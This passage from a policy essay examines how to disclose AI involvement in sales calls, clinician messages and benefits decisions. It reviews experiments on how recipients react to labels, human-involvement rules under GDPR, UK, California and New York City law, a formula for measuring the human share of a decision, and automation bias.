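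The comparison with ministers and lawyers is weaker here. Hardly anyone believes that a minister writes every letter, so the signature misleads few people. Patients do expect a clinician to have read a message signed in the clinician's own name, including any sympathy it offers as well as the advice. If an AI draft says the clinician is sorry that the patient feels unwell, the clinician adopts that sentence by sending it, perhaps without noticing it. No court would award damages for that, but the patient has a false idea of how much attention she received. As AI drafts become familiar, patients may come to read such signatures the way they read a minister's. Until then, the clinician is badly placed to decide what the patient would want to know, since Fang, Wen and Lee found that readers consider disclosure more necessary than writers do.

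Supporters of naming a responsible person reply that a label creates no remedy. If the clinic had printed "AI helped to write this message" above the advice, the patient still wouldn't know whether the clinician had read it, and she would have no better claim if it harmed her. A label might even weaken her position, because an organisation could treat it as a warning that shifts the risk to her. The clinic in the Hamm case made a similar argument, that consumers know AI chatbots make mistakes and therefore wouldn't rely on their answers without checking them. The court disagreed. It found that many consumers put particular trust in answers from a computer, and added that the clinic probably wouldn't have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

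That reply shows that a label is not enough, but it does not show that a name makes the label unnecessary. The two serve different purposes and are easy to combine. Under AB 3030, a patient who gets an unreviewed message receives both a disclaimer and a way to reach a person. Under the European Commission's rule, AI agents must similarly disclose both that they are artificial and whom they act for. The Commission explains in paragraph 31 of its guidelines that people need to know who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the consequences.

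This could easily extend to messages that a person sends. The clinic in Case B could write, "AI drafted this reply. I am responsible for the advice, and you can reach me on this number." The clinician might look at the draft for longer than twenty seconds before signing this 18-word statement. Leaving out its first sentence is defensible if the clinician has examined the advice as thoroughly as Article 50(4) requires of an editor. The patient can't see whether that happened, so the case for giving a name without an AI label depends on whether anyone else can check.

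## What recipients understand and how they react

Labels, levels and descriptions of roles are useful only if recipients understand them and can act on them. Researchers have tested this by measuring understanding, trust and decisions, which are easy to confuse. The patient in Case B understands a notice if she can say afterwards who wrote the advice and whether a clinician checked it. Her trust is how honest, competent or credible she finds the message and its sender. The notice improves her decision if it leads her to phone the clinic when the advice is wrong and to follow the advice when it is right. A notice could easily lower her trust without improving her understanding or her decision, so a study that measures only trust can't show whether disclosure works.

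### Sales calls and customer chats

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Customers who didn't know the caller was a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to a proficient worker, and about four times as often as those who spoke to an inexperienced one. When the company disclosed the chatbot before the conversation began, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

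This is strong evidence that a notice changes what people do, but not that it helps them, because the customers who declined to buy may have avoided something they didn't need or missed something they did need. The study had no mixed calls, so it applies to the first two minutes of Case A but not to the six minutes after the handover. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, which suggests that the effect would be smaller today. Disclosing the chatbot later in the call also reduced the loss of sales, which gives companies a reason to delay the notice unless a law such as Article 50(1) requires it at the start.

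Gnewuch and colleagues studied a chat service that combined a chatbot with human employees. For two weeks in February 2019, a multinational telecommunications company randomly divided 8,966 customers who opened a chat on its website into four groups. All of them met "Lisa, an automated chatbot". The software passed a customer's message to an employee unless its confidence score for identifying the request was above 95%. The employee could approve a suggested answer, edit it or write a new one. Employees stepped in during 61% of the chats.

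The company told one group nothing about the employees who stepped in when Lisa, the chatbot, did not know the answer. It told a second group in the welcome message that in such cases "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". A third group got a similar notice only when an employee stepped in, and the fourth got both notices.

| When the company disclosed the employees | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee minutes per chat |
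|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| At both points | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

Gnewuch and colleagues think customers wrote more because they wanted to make a good impression. A customer might type "wrong bill" if they believe only software will read the message, but write a greeting, a full sentence and a polite question if an employee might read it. The chatbot handled keywords better than full sentences, so it passed more of these longer messages to staff.

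An online experiment with 288 people supports this explanation. They asked a chatbot about an unexpectedly high phone bill and then rated how much they had worried about the impression they made. The average rating was 2.7 out of 7 among those who got no notice about employees, and between 3.5 and 3.7 among those who did. People who worried more also wrote in a more human-oriented way. In a further experiment with 410 people, a neutrally worded notice had the same effect, which ruled out the possibility that customers wrote more only because they had been told that the chatbot might not know the answer.

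The explanation fits the notice at the start better than the later one. When customers learned about the employee partway through, their messages were hardly longer, yet employees sent 38% more replies. The averages hide some of the change because they include messages customers wrote before they saw the notice. But customers may also keep the conversation going simply because they know a person is answering.

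Employees did the extra work, which Gnewuch and colleagues estimate raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%, matching the increase in replies. Chats also lasted about a minute longer with either notice. Current language models handle full sentences much better than a 2019 chatbot did, so this part of the cost has probably fallen, but people presumably still care what a human reader thinks of them. If the company in Case A told customers about its agents but still scored those agents on call length, their scores would suffer because of the disclosure.

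The notices had little measurable benefit for customers. They did not significantly change whether the chat solved the customer's problem, and the notice at the start made customers' language slightly more negative. Customers who got that notice were also more likely to ask for an employee, although only 3% of all chats contained such a request. Still, most participants in the online experiment said they would want to know about human involvement, and participants said they would feel fooled if they later found out that a company had deliberately hidden it.

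### Whether people understand the wording

Readers tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that no person was involved. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them, though they didn't equate "AI-generated" with "false". The effect was about a third as large as that of a "False" label, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*.

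To find out why people distrust headlines labeled "AI-generated", Altay and Gilardi gave people different definitions of the term, starting with a weak one, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*. They concluded that readers assume the headlines were fully automated. A patient who assumed the same about the message in Case B would be nearly right, because the clinician hardly looked at the draft, but she would be badly wrong if the clinician had rewritten most of it.

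More precise wording helps most readers but not all. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 642 people a short text in favour of remote work, supposedly a work email or social media post by someone called JT. They told some readers that JT wrote it without any AI, others that an AI tool wrote it "without any assistance or oversight by JT", and others that JT partly wrote it and used an AI tool "to assist them to refine and present their thoughts".

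The researchers then immediately asked readers whether a human, AI, or both had written the text. Only 4.1% answered incorrectly when JT had written alone, compared with 18.4% when AI had assisted and 22.3% when AI had written alone. Nearly one in five readers misreported mixed authorship just after reading a plain description of it. But the mixture doesn't seem to be the problem, because readers made slightly more mistakes when AI had written everything. Some may have considered JT the author in both cases because JT had sent the text.

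People can also miss a notice. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 people who read short news articles in a laboratory. The researchers put the notice at the top of the article and told participants to read it first, but six later said they hadn't noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded those six, so the results describe unusually attentive readers. Some of the others still found the one-line notices unclear, understandably, since one notice credited AI with "an extra layer to the editing process".

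Pictures can mislead readers about how much AI contributed. In the study by Kusters and colleagues, 32 participants read articles that were mostly a journalist's work or mostly AI's. The study tested four displays: a short text, a row of person and robot icons showing who worked when, a timeline of tasks, and the chatbot. Most readers could tell the two kinds of article apart with any of the displays, but the row of icons made AI's part in the mostly human articles look larger than it was. With the icons, the odds that a reader would choose a category with more AI were about 3.7 times as high as with the short text.

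The row of icons misled readers, probably because each icon takes up the same space, however small the contribution. One participant said the display suggested that the roles were split "half half". The timeline of tasks made readers see more human involvement in the mostly AI articles, though the evidence for that effect is weaker. Readers rated the row of icons clearer than the text or the chatbot, so a display can seem clear and still mislead. The EU's icons for generated and modified content need to be tested for what people take them to mean, not just for whether people like them.

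Recipients also tend to believe a notice whether or not it is true, and they have little chance of noticing a false one. In the online experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, the chatbot announced a human colleague and then paused for 50 seconds to make this believable, but no employee took part in any of the chats. Participants who saw only that announcement rated their belief that an employee was involved at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for those who saw no notice.

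### How much trust each wording costs

The "AI penalty" in the title of Sahebi and colleagues' paper applies mostly to texts written entirely by AI. Their main results come from the 547 people who correctly identified the author. On a seven-point scale, these readers rated JT's trustworthiness at about 5.6 when JT wrote alone and 4.1 when AI wrote everything. With AI assistance, the rating fell to 4.8 for the social media post and 5.4 for the work email, though the drop for the email was not significant. Readers found AI-assisted texts somewhat less authentic than human ones but were about as willing to use the information in them.

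News readers seem to make a similar distinction. *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider, compares the labels "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" in an experiment. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those with either of the other labels. The university doesn't give the size of the gap or mention any difference between "influenced" and "assisted". If readers treat those two words alike, a scale doesn't need both. The experiment measured credibility, so it can't show what readers thought "AI-influenced" meant.

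Readers can respond to much finer grades of AI involvement if the grades are percentages. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of various texts. They then told each person that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, highlighted the sentences it had supposedly worked on, and asked for new ratings. AI had actually written all the texts. The larger the stated share, the more the writers' ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

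Trust, caring and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a letter to a friend in hospital. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had supplied just 10% of it. These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary label, because participants formed an opinion of the author first, then unexpectedly learned about the AI involvement and answered the same questions again. Someone who reads a label at the top knows about the AI before forming an opinion.

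Some of Nakano's participants thought better of an author when they learned that AI had contributed nothing. This complicates the results of Sahebi and colleagues, whose comparison text came with an explicit statement that JT had used no AI. Part of the gap they found may reflect added trust in writing confirmed as human. Their experiment didn't test an email with no statement about AI, which is what most emails are like, so it can't show how much trust JT would lose by disclosing AI use instead of saying nothing.

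Prajod and colleagues compared articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice and a detailed notice, and found that average trust was lowest with the detailed notice. For heavy AI use, the one-line notice read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The detailed notice used nearly 60 words to list the tasks AI had done, confirm that human editors had reviewed the article and give an address for reporting errors. Average trust was 10.3 out of 15 without a notice, 10.4 with one line and 9.9 with the detailed notice. The drop was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles.

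Readers' willingness to subscribe to the fictional news outlet fell more sharply, from 50% without a notice to 44% with a one-line notice and 28% with the detailed notice. Yet 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the detailed version, and 8 of the 11 who preferred one line suggested adding details on demand. The study is small, and everyone read the articles without a notice first, so some of the change could come from the order. It also can't show which part of the detailed notice put people off. It may have been the list of AI's tasks or the phrases about transparency and accountability, which sound like a press release.

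Other news experiments have produced conflicting results on whether mixed labels reduce trust at all. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested disclosures for specific journalistic tasks on 683 people and found that each made the news seem less trustworthy, though by differing amounts. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from 997 people, in which bylines crediting AI, or AI and a human together, made no significant difference to credibility. The label "AI-assisted" seems to reduce trust in a sender by a moderate amount at most, and possibly not at all, while "AI-generated" usually reduces it more.

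One explanation for the loss of trust is that readers can't tell which parts of the work the person did or who is responsible for the result. Schilke and Reimann argued this in 2025, according to a summary by Sahebi and colleagues. If they are right, describing each role should preserve more trust than a vague label, because it would remove that doubt. The results from Prajod and from Mattis give this idea little support so far, although neither experiment tested it directly.

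### When people find out later

Companies that don't disclose their use of AI may keep their customers' trust until someone finds out. In an experiment described in *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), 1,500 people read public health messages and didn't suspect AI in the professional-quality ones when its use wasn't disclosed. Disclosing AI at the start made the message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility, while revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* reports a similar pattern. Bylines that disclosed AI did no significant harm, but revealing hidden AI use later lowered the credibility of both the article and its source.

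The sales calls, where a later notice softened the effect of disclosure, don't necessarily contradict this. Luo and colleagues counted purchases, and a company could make a sale and still lose the customer's trust. If the broadband company in Case A mentioned the AI only after the customer had agreed to the new price, it might keep her contract this year but lose it the next.

### When people want to be told

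When researchers ask directly, most people say they want disclosure. Fang and colleagues cite a survey of over 6,000 people by Trusting News, an organisation that studies trust in journalism, in which 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues rated the importance of disclosure at 5.4 out of 7. Asking for more information in a survey takes no effort, so these figures are poor evidence that people would read the disclosures.

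Surveys that ask when disclosure is necessary are more useful. Fang and colleagues found that people were more likely to consider disclosure necessary if the writer had used the AI's text with few changes, or couldn't have produced comparable work alone. Among readers, the odds of considering it necessary were about 2.6 times as high when the writer had used the text almost unchanged. The writer's effort made no significant difference, nor did whether the text was meant to teach, entertain or help someone evaluate the writer.

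In Case B, the clinician kept almost all of the draft but could have written similar advice without it, so these two factors support opposite conclusions. The survey's result on effort raises a problem for rules that drop the label after a careful review, though the survey described effort spent writing with AI, not checking its output.

Human checking seems to matter to researchers who read each other's papers. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists about disclosing AI use in 21 research tasks. The respondents thought disclosure was less necessary when a person had led the work and closely verified the AI's output. They also expected authors to declare that they took responsibility for the result.

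Mohapatra and Pruthi then analysed 13,867 real disclosure statements from two conferences. 98% of the statements at one conference and 77% at the other contained no such declaration. Authors most often disclosed that AI had polished their text or edited their code, uses that respondents considered less important to know about. Authors may have been following vague instructions, but they may also find it easiest to disclose the least embarrassing uses.

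### Better decisions

None of these experiments shows that disclosure led recipients to make better decisions. The table lists each experiment's findings on understanding, trust and behaviour.

| Study | Understanding | Trust | Decisions and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | None reported | Callers seemed less knowledgeable and empathetic | Far fewer purchases |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Participants believed the notice, even when it was false | Slightly more negative language with the notice at the start | More human-oriented messages; no change in problems solved |
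| Altay and Gilardi | Readers assumed full automation | Headlines seemed less accurate | Less willingness to share |
| Sahebi and colleagues | 18.4% misidentified the author of the AI-assisted text | Fell mainly when AI wrote alone | Less willingness to use information that AI wrote alone |
| *Are all uses of AI created equal?* | None reported | Lowest for "AI-generated" | None reported |
| Nakano and colleagues | None reported | Fell as AI's stated share rose | Less desire for further contact with the author |
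| Prajod and colleagues | 6 of 40 missed a notice | Fell only with the detailed notice | More checking of sources, fewer subscriptions |
| Kusters and colleagues | Mostly correct, but the display shifted some answers | None reported | None reported |

Altay and Gilardi came closest to testing decisions, because they knew which headlines were true. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made readers more sceptical but no better at judging which headlines to believe, since it lowered belief in both true and false ones, whether a human or an AI had written them.

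Prajod and colleagues found a more promising reaction. Readers could spend a token to see an article's source, and believed that their tokens were limited. They did so for 31% of articles without a notice, 42% of those with a one-line notice and 46% of those with a detailed notice. Checking the source of a doubtful text is sensible, and a patient might ask a pharmacist about the advice in Case B for the same reason. But more readers mentioned interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking, and a few wanted to see how the tokens worked. The study didn't measure whether checking improved anyone's judgement of the article.

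Disclosure might make some people worse off. *The disclosure dilemma* reports that people who knew from the start that AI had produced a health message retained 17% less of its information. If this holds for personal advice, a patient who sees an AI notice could remember less about how to take her tablets, which would harm her whenever the advice is sound. A single conference paper isn't enough to justify leaving out the notice, but a clinic could easily test whether its patients remember the instructions.

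### A useful signal or a penalty for honesty

People who rate AI-assisted work lower may be reacting sensibly, or they may be punishing the sender for being honest. Most of these experiments showed readers the same text, or texts of similar quality, under different labels, so the lower ratings don't reflect worse writing. They could still be reasonable, since patients, for example, usually can't check medical advice themselves, and a label could be a fair guide to how carefully the sender worked. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many mistakes real AI-assisted and human messages contain.

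For apologies, thanks and sympathy, the label is informative even if the text is perfect. Such messages are valued partly because they show that someone took the trouble to write them, and an AI-written message shows much less of that. Nakano's participants therefore reasonably reacted most strongly to personal letters. The patient in Case B has good reason to discount the sympathy in her message, but much less reason to discount the medical advice if a clinician has checked it. A label on the whole message doesn't let her separate the two, but a role-by-role description could disclose that AI wrote the text and a clinician checked the advice.

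For factual statements, the evidence points more towards prejudice, because readers gave lower ratings to true headlines as well as false ones. Sahebi and colleagues warn that this rewards people for not disclosing AI use. They describe a "disclosure paradox" in which people consider disclosure important but have less trust in those who disclose. A clinic that labels its AI drafts may look worse than a competitor that uses the same software without disclosing it, at least until someone exposes the competitor.

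The warning is fair, but the paradox is weaker for mixed work than its name suggests. Sahebi and colleagues asked people how they would view a text if its writer disclosed using AI to help. The researchers had expected a clearly negative answer, but the average was 4.2 on a scale where 4 was neutral. People's predictions were roughly right for AI-assisted work emails, which lost hardly any trust.

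A legal duty to disclose could reduce the advantage of staying silent, because competitors would have to disclose as well. It would not remove the distrust. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that the negative effect is the same whether disclosure is voluntary or required. A legal duty would also do nothing about a competitor that breaks the law, unless somebody can detect the AI.

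### From news articles to calls and decisions

Most of this evidence comes from people reading on a screen, often about subjects that hardly affect them, so it is a poor guide to how well people understand a notice during a phone call. If 6 out of 40 people miss a written notice after being told to read it, some customers in Case A will surely miss a spoken one while they wait to hear about a fee. Customers also can't reread a spoken notice.

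The broadband company would probably lose fewer sales after a spoken notice than these experiments suggest, because its customer's contract is about to end and she has more reason to stay on the line than someone who gets an unexpected sales call. None of the experiments tested a notice that a human agent is reading an AI's lines, the disclosure that matters most in the last six minutes of her call.

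For Case B, the best comparisons are the work email, where AI assistance barely reduced trust, and the personal letters, where it reduced trust a lot. A message from a clinician shares features with both. Patients would probably react mildly to a notice of AI involvement on routine instructions and more strongly to one on a message meant to comfort them.

The results are hardest to apply to Case C. People who distrust a news outlet can read another one, but a claimant can't take her application to a different benefits agency. Her reaction will also depend on the outcome. Sahebi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people considered AI decisions fairer and more trustworthy when the decisions were favourable. A claimant who has been refused is therefore likely to distrust the AI, however well the agency describes the AI's role.

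The agency should care more about whether claimants appeal wrong refusals than about their trust. It could test a notice describing the human and AI involvement by putting it in a random half of its refusal letters, then counting the appeals and their results. If the notice helps, more claimants should overturn wrong refusals. If it only makes people suspicious, the agency would get more appeals but hardly any more successful ones.

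## How much human involvement is enough, and can it be checked

All four positions depend at some point on a claim about what a person did, and the recipient can't verify that claim. Under the EU's guidelines, a company can leave the AI notice off a reply that someone "properly reviewed". A scale may put the clinician in Case B at a level that assumes they can rewrite the draft. A role-by-role description uses words like "checked", and a signature suggests that the signatory read the message.

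Rules on decisions about loans, jobs and benefits often give people extra rights only when proper human involvement is missing, so lawmakers have had to define it. An organisation that can point to human involvement usually avoids the extra duties, which gives it a reason to overstate its employees' part. These rules mostly concern situations like Case C, but a clinic or a call centre could use the same definitions.

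### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It works as a ban, so it applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

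Read literally, the word "solely" would let an agency avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm". *OQ v Land Hessen*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 7 December 2023, makes that risky. In that case, a lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

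The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

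If caseworkers in Case C confirm almost every refusal, a court could similarly treat the model's recommendation as the decision. The argument is somewhat weaker because a single agency runs the model and employs the caseworker, so it can't blame another organisation for a missing explanation. But the court also gave "decision" a broad meaning, and that reasoning would fit Case C well. The agency would then need a law that authorises the automated decision. The claimant could demand that a person look at her objections, which would probably help her more than the original five-minute review.

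The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Caseworkers may confirm 98% of a model's recommendations because they don't read the files, or because they read them and the model is right 98% of the time.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Some clicks by a person clearly don't count as meaningful involvement, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful". The only mandatory factor is how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person). A minister can settle by regulation whether particular kinds of case have meaningful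 human involvement.

The Act also relaxes the ban by letting organisations fully automate most kinds of significant decision if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data. A person claiming a disability benefit may therefore have more protection than the claimant in Case C, whose refusal is based on her wages.

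For the intelligence services, the same section sets a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A button for overruling the model would therefore be enough to keep a decision out of that category, even if the caseworker never opened the file. Parliament could have used the same test for everyone else but chose different words, which is a good argument for reading "meaningful" as requiring some actual consideration of the case.

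*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report with the law firm Shoosmiths on automated decisions, similarly interprets the duty as requiring a skilled reviewer to consider the case promptly, rather than make a "token gesture". An inspector could check skill fairly easily by looking at the reviewer's training, and promptness by comparing the time of the review with the time of the decision.

### California's three conditions

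California's privacy regulations come closer to a usable definition. Their rules on automated decision-making technology apply when it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about credit, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide "without human involvement". The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

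Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, set out three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Francis and Gluck call this a relatively high bar.

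An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included Case C if a business had run it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition after public comments, to simplify compliance and concentrate on the riskier uses. The agency also removed from the risk assessment rules language about evaluating the need for human involvement. California's separate employment regulations still apply when a person makes the final decision, as long as the software influenced or supported it.

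The privacy regulations don't apply to a public benefits agency, but suppose a lender used the arrangement in Case C for loan applications. Its employee knows how to read the recommendation and has the power to reject it, so two of the conditions are easy to meet. The remaining one depends on what the employee does in the five minutes. Reading only the model's page of reasons wouldn't be enough, because the application and wage records are also relevant, but comparing them with those reasons probably would be.

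The lender has a lot to gain from concluding that its employee meets the conditions, because it would then not have to notify applicants before using the model, let them opt out, or explain on request how the model contributed to the decision. An applicant who received no notice would have little reason to suspect that the lender had overrated its employee's review.

### New York City's hiring law

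New York City has already tried letting employers judge their own use of software. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion, including early screening. The law took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent bias audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

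*Null Compliance* (2024) sets out how the city defines "substantially assist or replace". The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer must use it in one of three ways:

- as the only factor in the decision;
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's own judgement.

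Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Suppose one gives the software's score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and references. The score outweighs each of them, so the law applies. If another gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and the references 33%, the law doesn't apply. A candidate can't see the weights, and recruiters who form an overall impression may not use weights at all.

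To find out how many employers complied, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each one, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers verified what the students found and invited the employers to correct it. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

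Outsiders can count the employers who comply but can't tell whether the other 95% broke the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Some employers used no such software, and others had decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. An employer might also have sent its notices by email, or hidden the audit so well that the students missed it.

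Employers also have reason to stay silent, because an audit that shows unequal results by sex or ethnic group could help someone sue for discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. This may be because the software is unusually fair, or because employers withheld worse results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

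When *Null Compliance* came out, the city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but a candidate who receives no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. According to a newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers disclosed nothing. The department has since become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), and has more money and staff. Extra inspectors will help only if they can see how employers weigh the scores.

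The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement. Employers that consider themselves exempt would also have to file, and give their reason. An employer that used the software and filed nothing would then be breaking the rule, and a false reason would at least be on record.

The table applies each test to Case C, or to a lender or employer that works in the same way.

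| Rule | What takes a decision outside it | Result in Case C |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after the SCHUFA ruling | The outcome doesn't depend strongly on an automated score or recommendation | Probably inside if caseworkers almost always confirm |
| UK, general rule | A person is meaningfully involved | Uncertain, since the caseworker spends five minutes on the file |
| UK, intelligence services | A person has an opportunity to influence the decision | Outside |
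| California, businesses | A reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Outside if the reviewer really compares the records |
| New York City, employers | The output is neither the only factor nor the weightiest, and doesn't overrule other conclusions | Probably inside, but the employer judges this for itself |

### Measuring the human share

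The SCHUFA ruling depends on how well someone who knew the score could predict the bank's answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) expresses a similar idea as a number between 0 and 1. Its main example is a weapon that identifies targets automatically and needs some human involvement before it fires, but the formula works for any decision that a person and a machine make together.

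The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define the human share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the automation contributes (the information it collected, its analysis and its choice). H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action without knowing Y, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. The model assumes that all of this remaining uncertainty comes from the person. A share of 0 means that Y fully determines the action, and a share of 1 means that knowing Y doesn't help predict it.

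In Case C, suppose the model recommends refusal for half of the claimants and approval for the rest, and caseworkers overrule both kinds of recommendation at the same rate, q. Half of the final decisions are then refusals, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If Y is just the recommendation, the human share is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q). For an override rate of 5%, that is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29.

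| Share of recommendations overruled | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

Caseworkers changed only 5% of the claims, so a share of 0.29 doesn't mean that they decided 29% of them. The last row looks odd but follows from the definition, because if caseworkers always did the opposite of what the model recommended, anyone who knew the recommendation could predict every outcome.

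The score can be the same whether people overrule the model carefully or at random. Suppose the model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A careful team of caseworkers overrules exactly those 50, so every decision is right. Another team overrules 50 recommendations at random. On average, it corrects 2.5 of the model's errors and reverses 47.5 correct recommendations, which leaves 95 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as the model would have made alone. Both teams overrule 5% of recommendations, so both have a human share of 0.29.

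Careful work can also produce a score of 0. A caseworker who studied every file and agreed with an accurate model each time would get the same score as one who never opened a file. So would a caseworker who overruled the model under a fixed rule, such as whenever the income difference was below $20, if the model had already calculated that difference. Under the full definition, Y includes the difference as well as the recommendation, and together they predict the caseworker's decision. The figures in the table take only the recommendation into account, so they are upper limits.

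Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model also assumes the people, the automation and the cases stay much the same over time, and that it ignores how long a decision takes. In the weapon example, they also assume that the operator knows how reliable the automation is and has the same priorities as its designers. A caseworker who has to write new reasons for every override may have different priorities, because the designers don't have to do that extra work. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model again, still describes its analysis as an initial step.

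The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show whether anyone considered a particular claimant's file. It works best as a warning. If it is close to 0 for a whole office, the agency should find out whether the model is excellent or the caseworkers have stopped checking its output. A high score doesn't prove that caseworkers are checking carefully, since random overrides would also produce one.

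Douer and Meyer use the model to consider two weapon operators, one who must authorise each attack and one who can only call it off. Both operators have the final word. They conclude that the human share is often low even when people have important functions. An operator who knows that the automation is reliable should usually follow it, and should do so more often as it improves. We should therefore expect the measured human share to fall as AI models improve, even among conscientious reviewers. A law that demanded a high share would penalise agencies for using accurate models.

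### Automation bias

Following a reliable model is sensible, but people also tend to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. In Case C, a caseworker with this bias would confirm a refusal even though the wage record on the next page belongs to somebody else.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds two flaws in policies that rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. First, according to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Second, the policies create a false sense of security. Because a person will check the results, an agency may adopt a model it would otherwise reject, and the people who built and chose the model then face less scrutiny when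 it causes harm.

The 2014 review by Onnasch and her colleagues also supports the first criticism. It found that people tend to cope worse with failures once automation helps them choose what to do. The model in Case C gives that kind of help, and the caseworker sees its recommendation before opening the file, so they may read the evidence with that recommendation already in mind.

Evidence from real workplaces is less discouraging. The health professionals in New York and the Netherlands mostly ignored or rewrote the AI's drafts, so they clearly weren't accepting whatever it offered. But the figures don't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in a draft, or how carefully they read the drafts they did use. Taobao's agents usually left the AI's text unchanged when they used it, but we can't say how much of this was bias without knowing how often the text was wrong.

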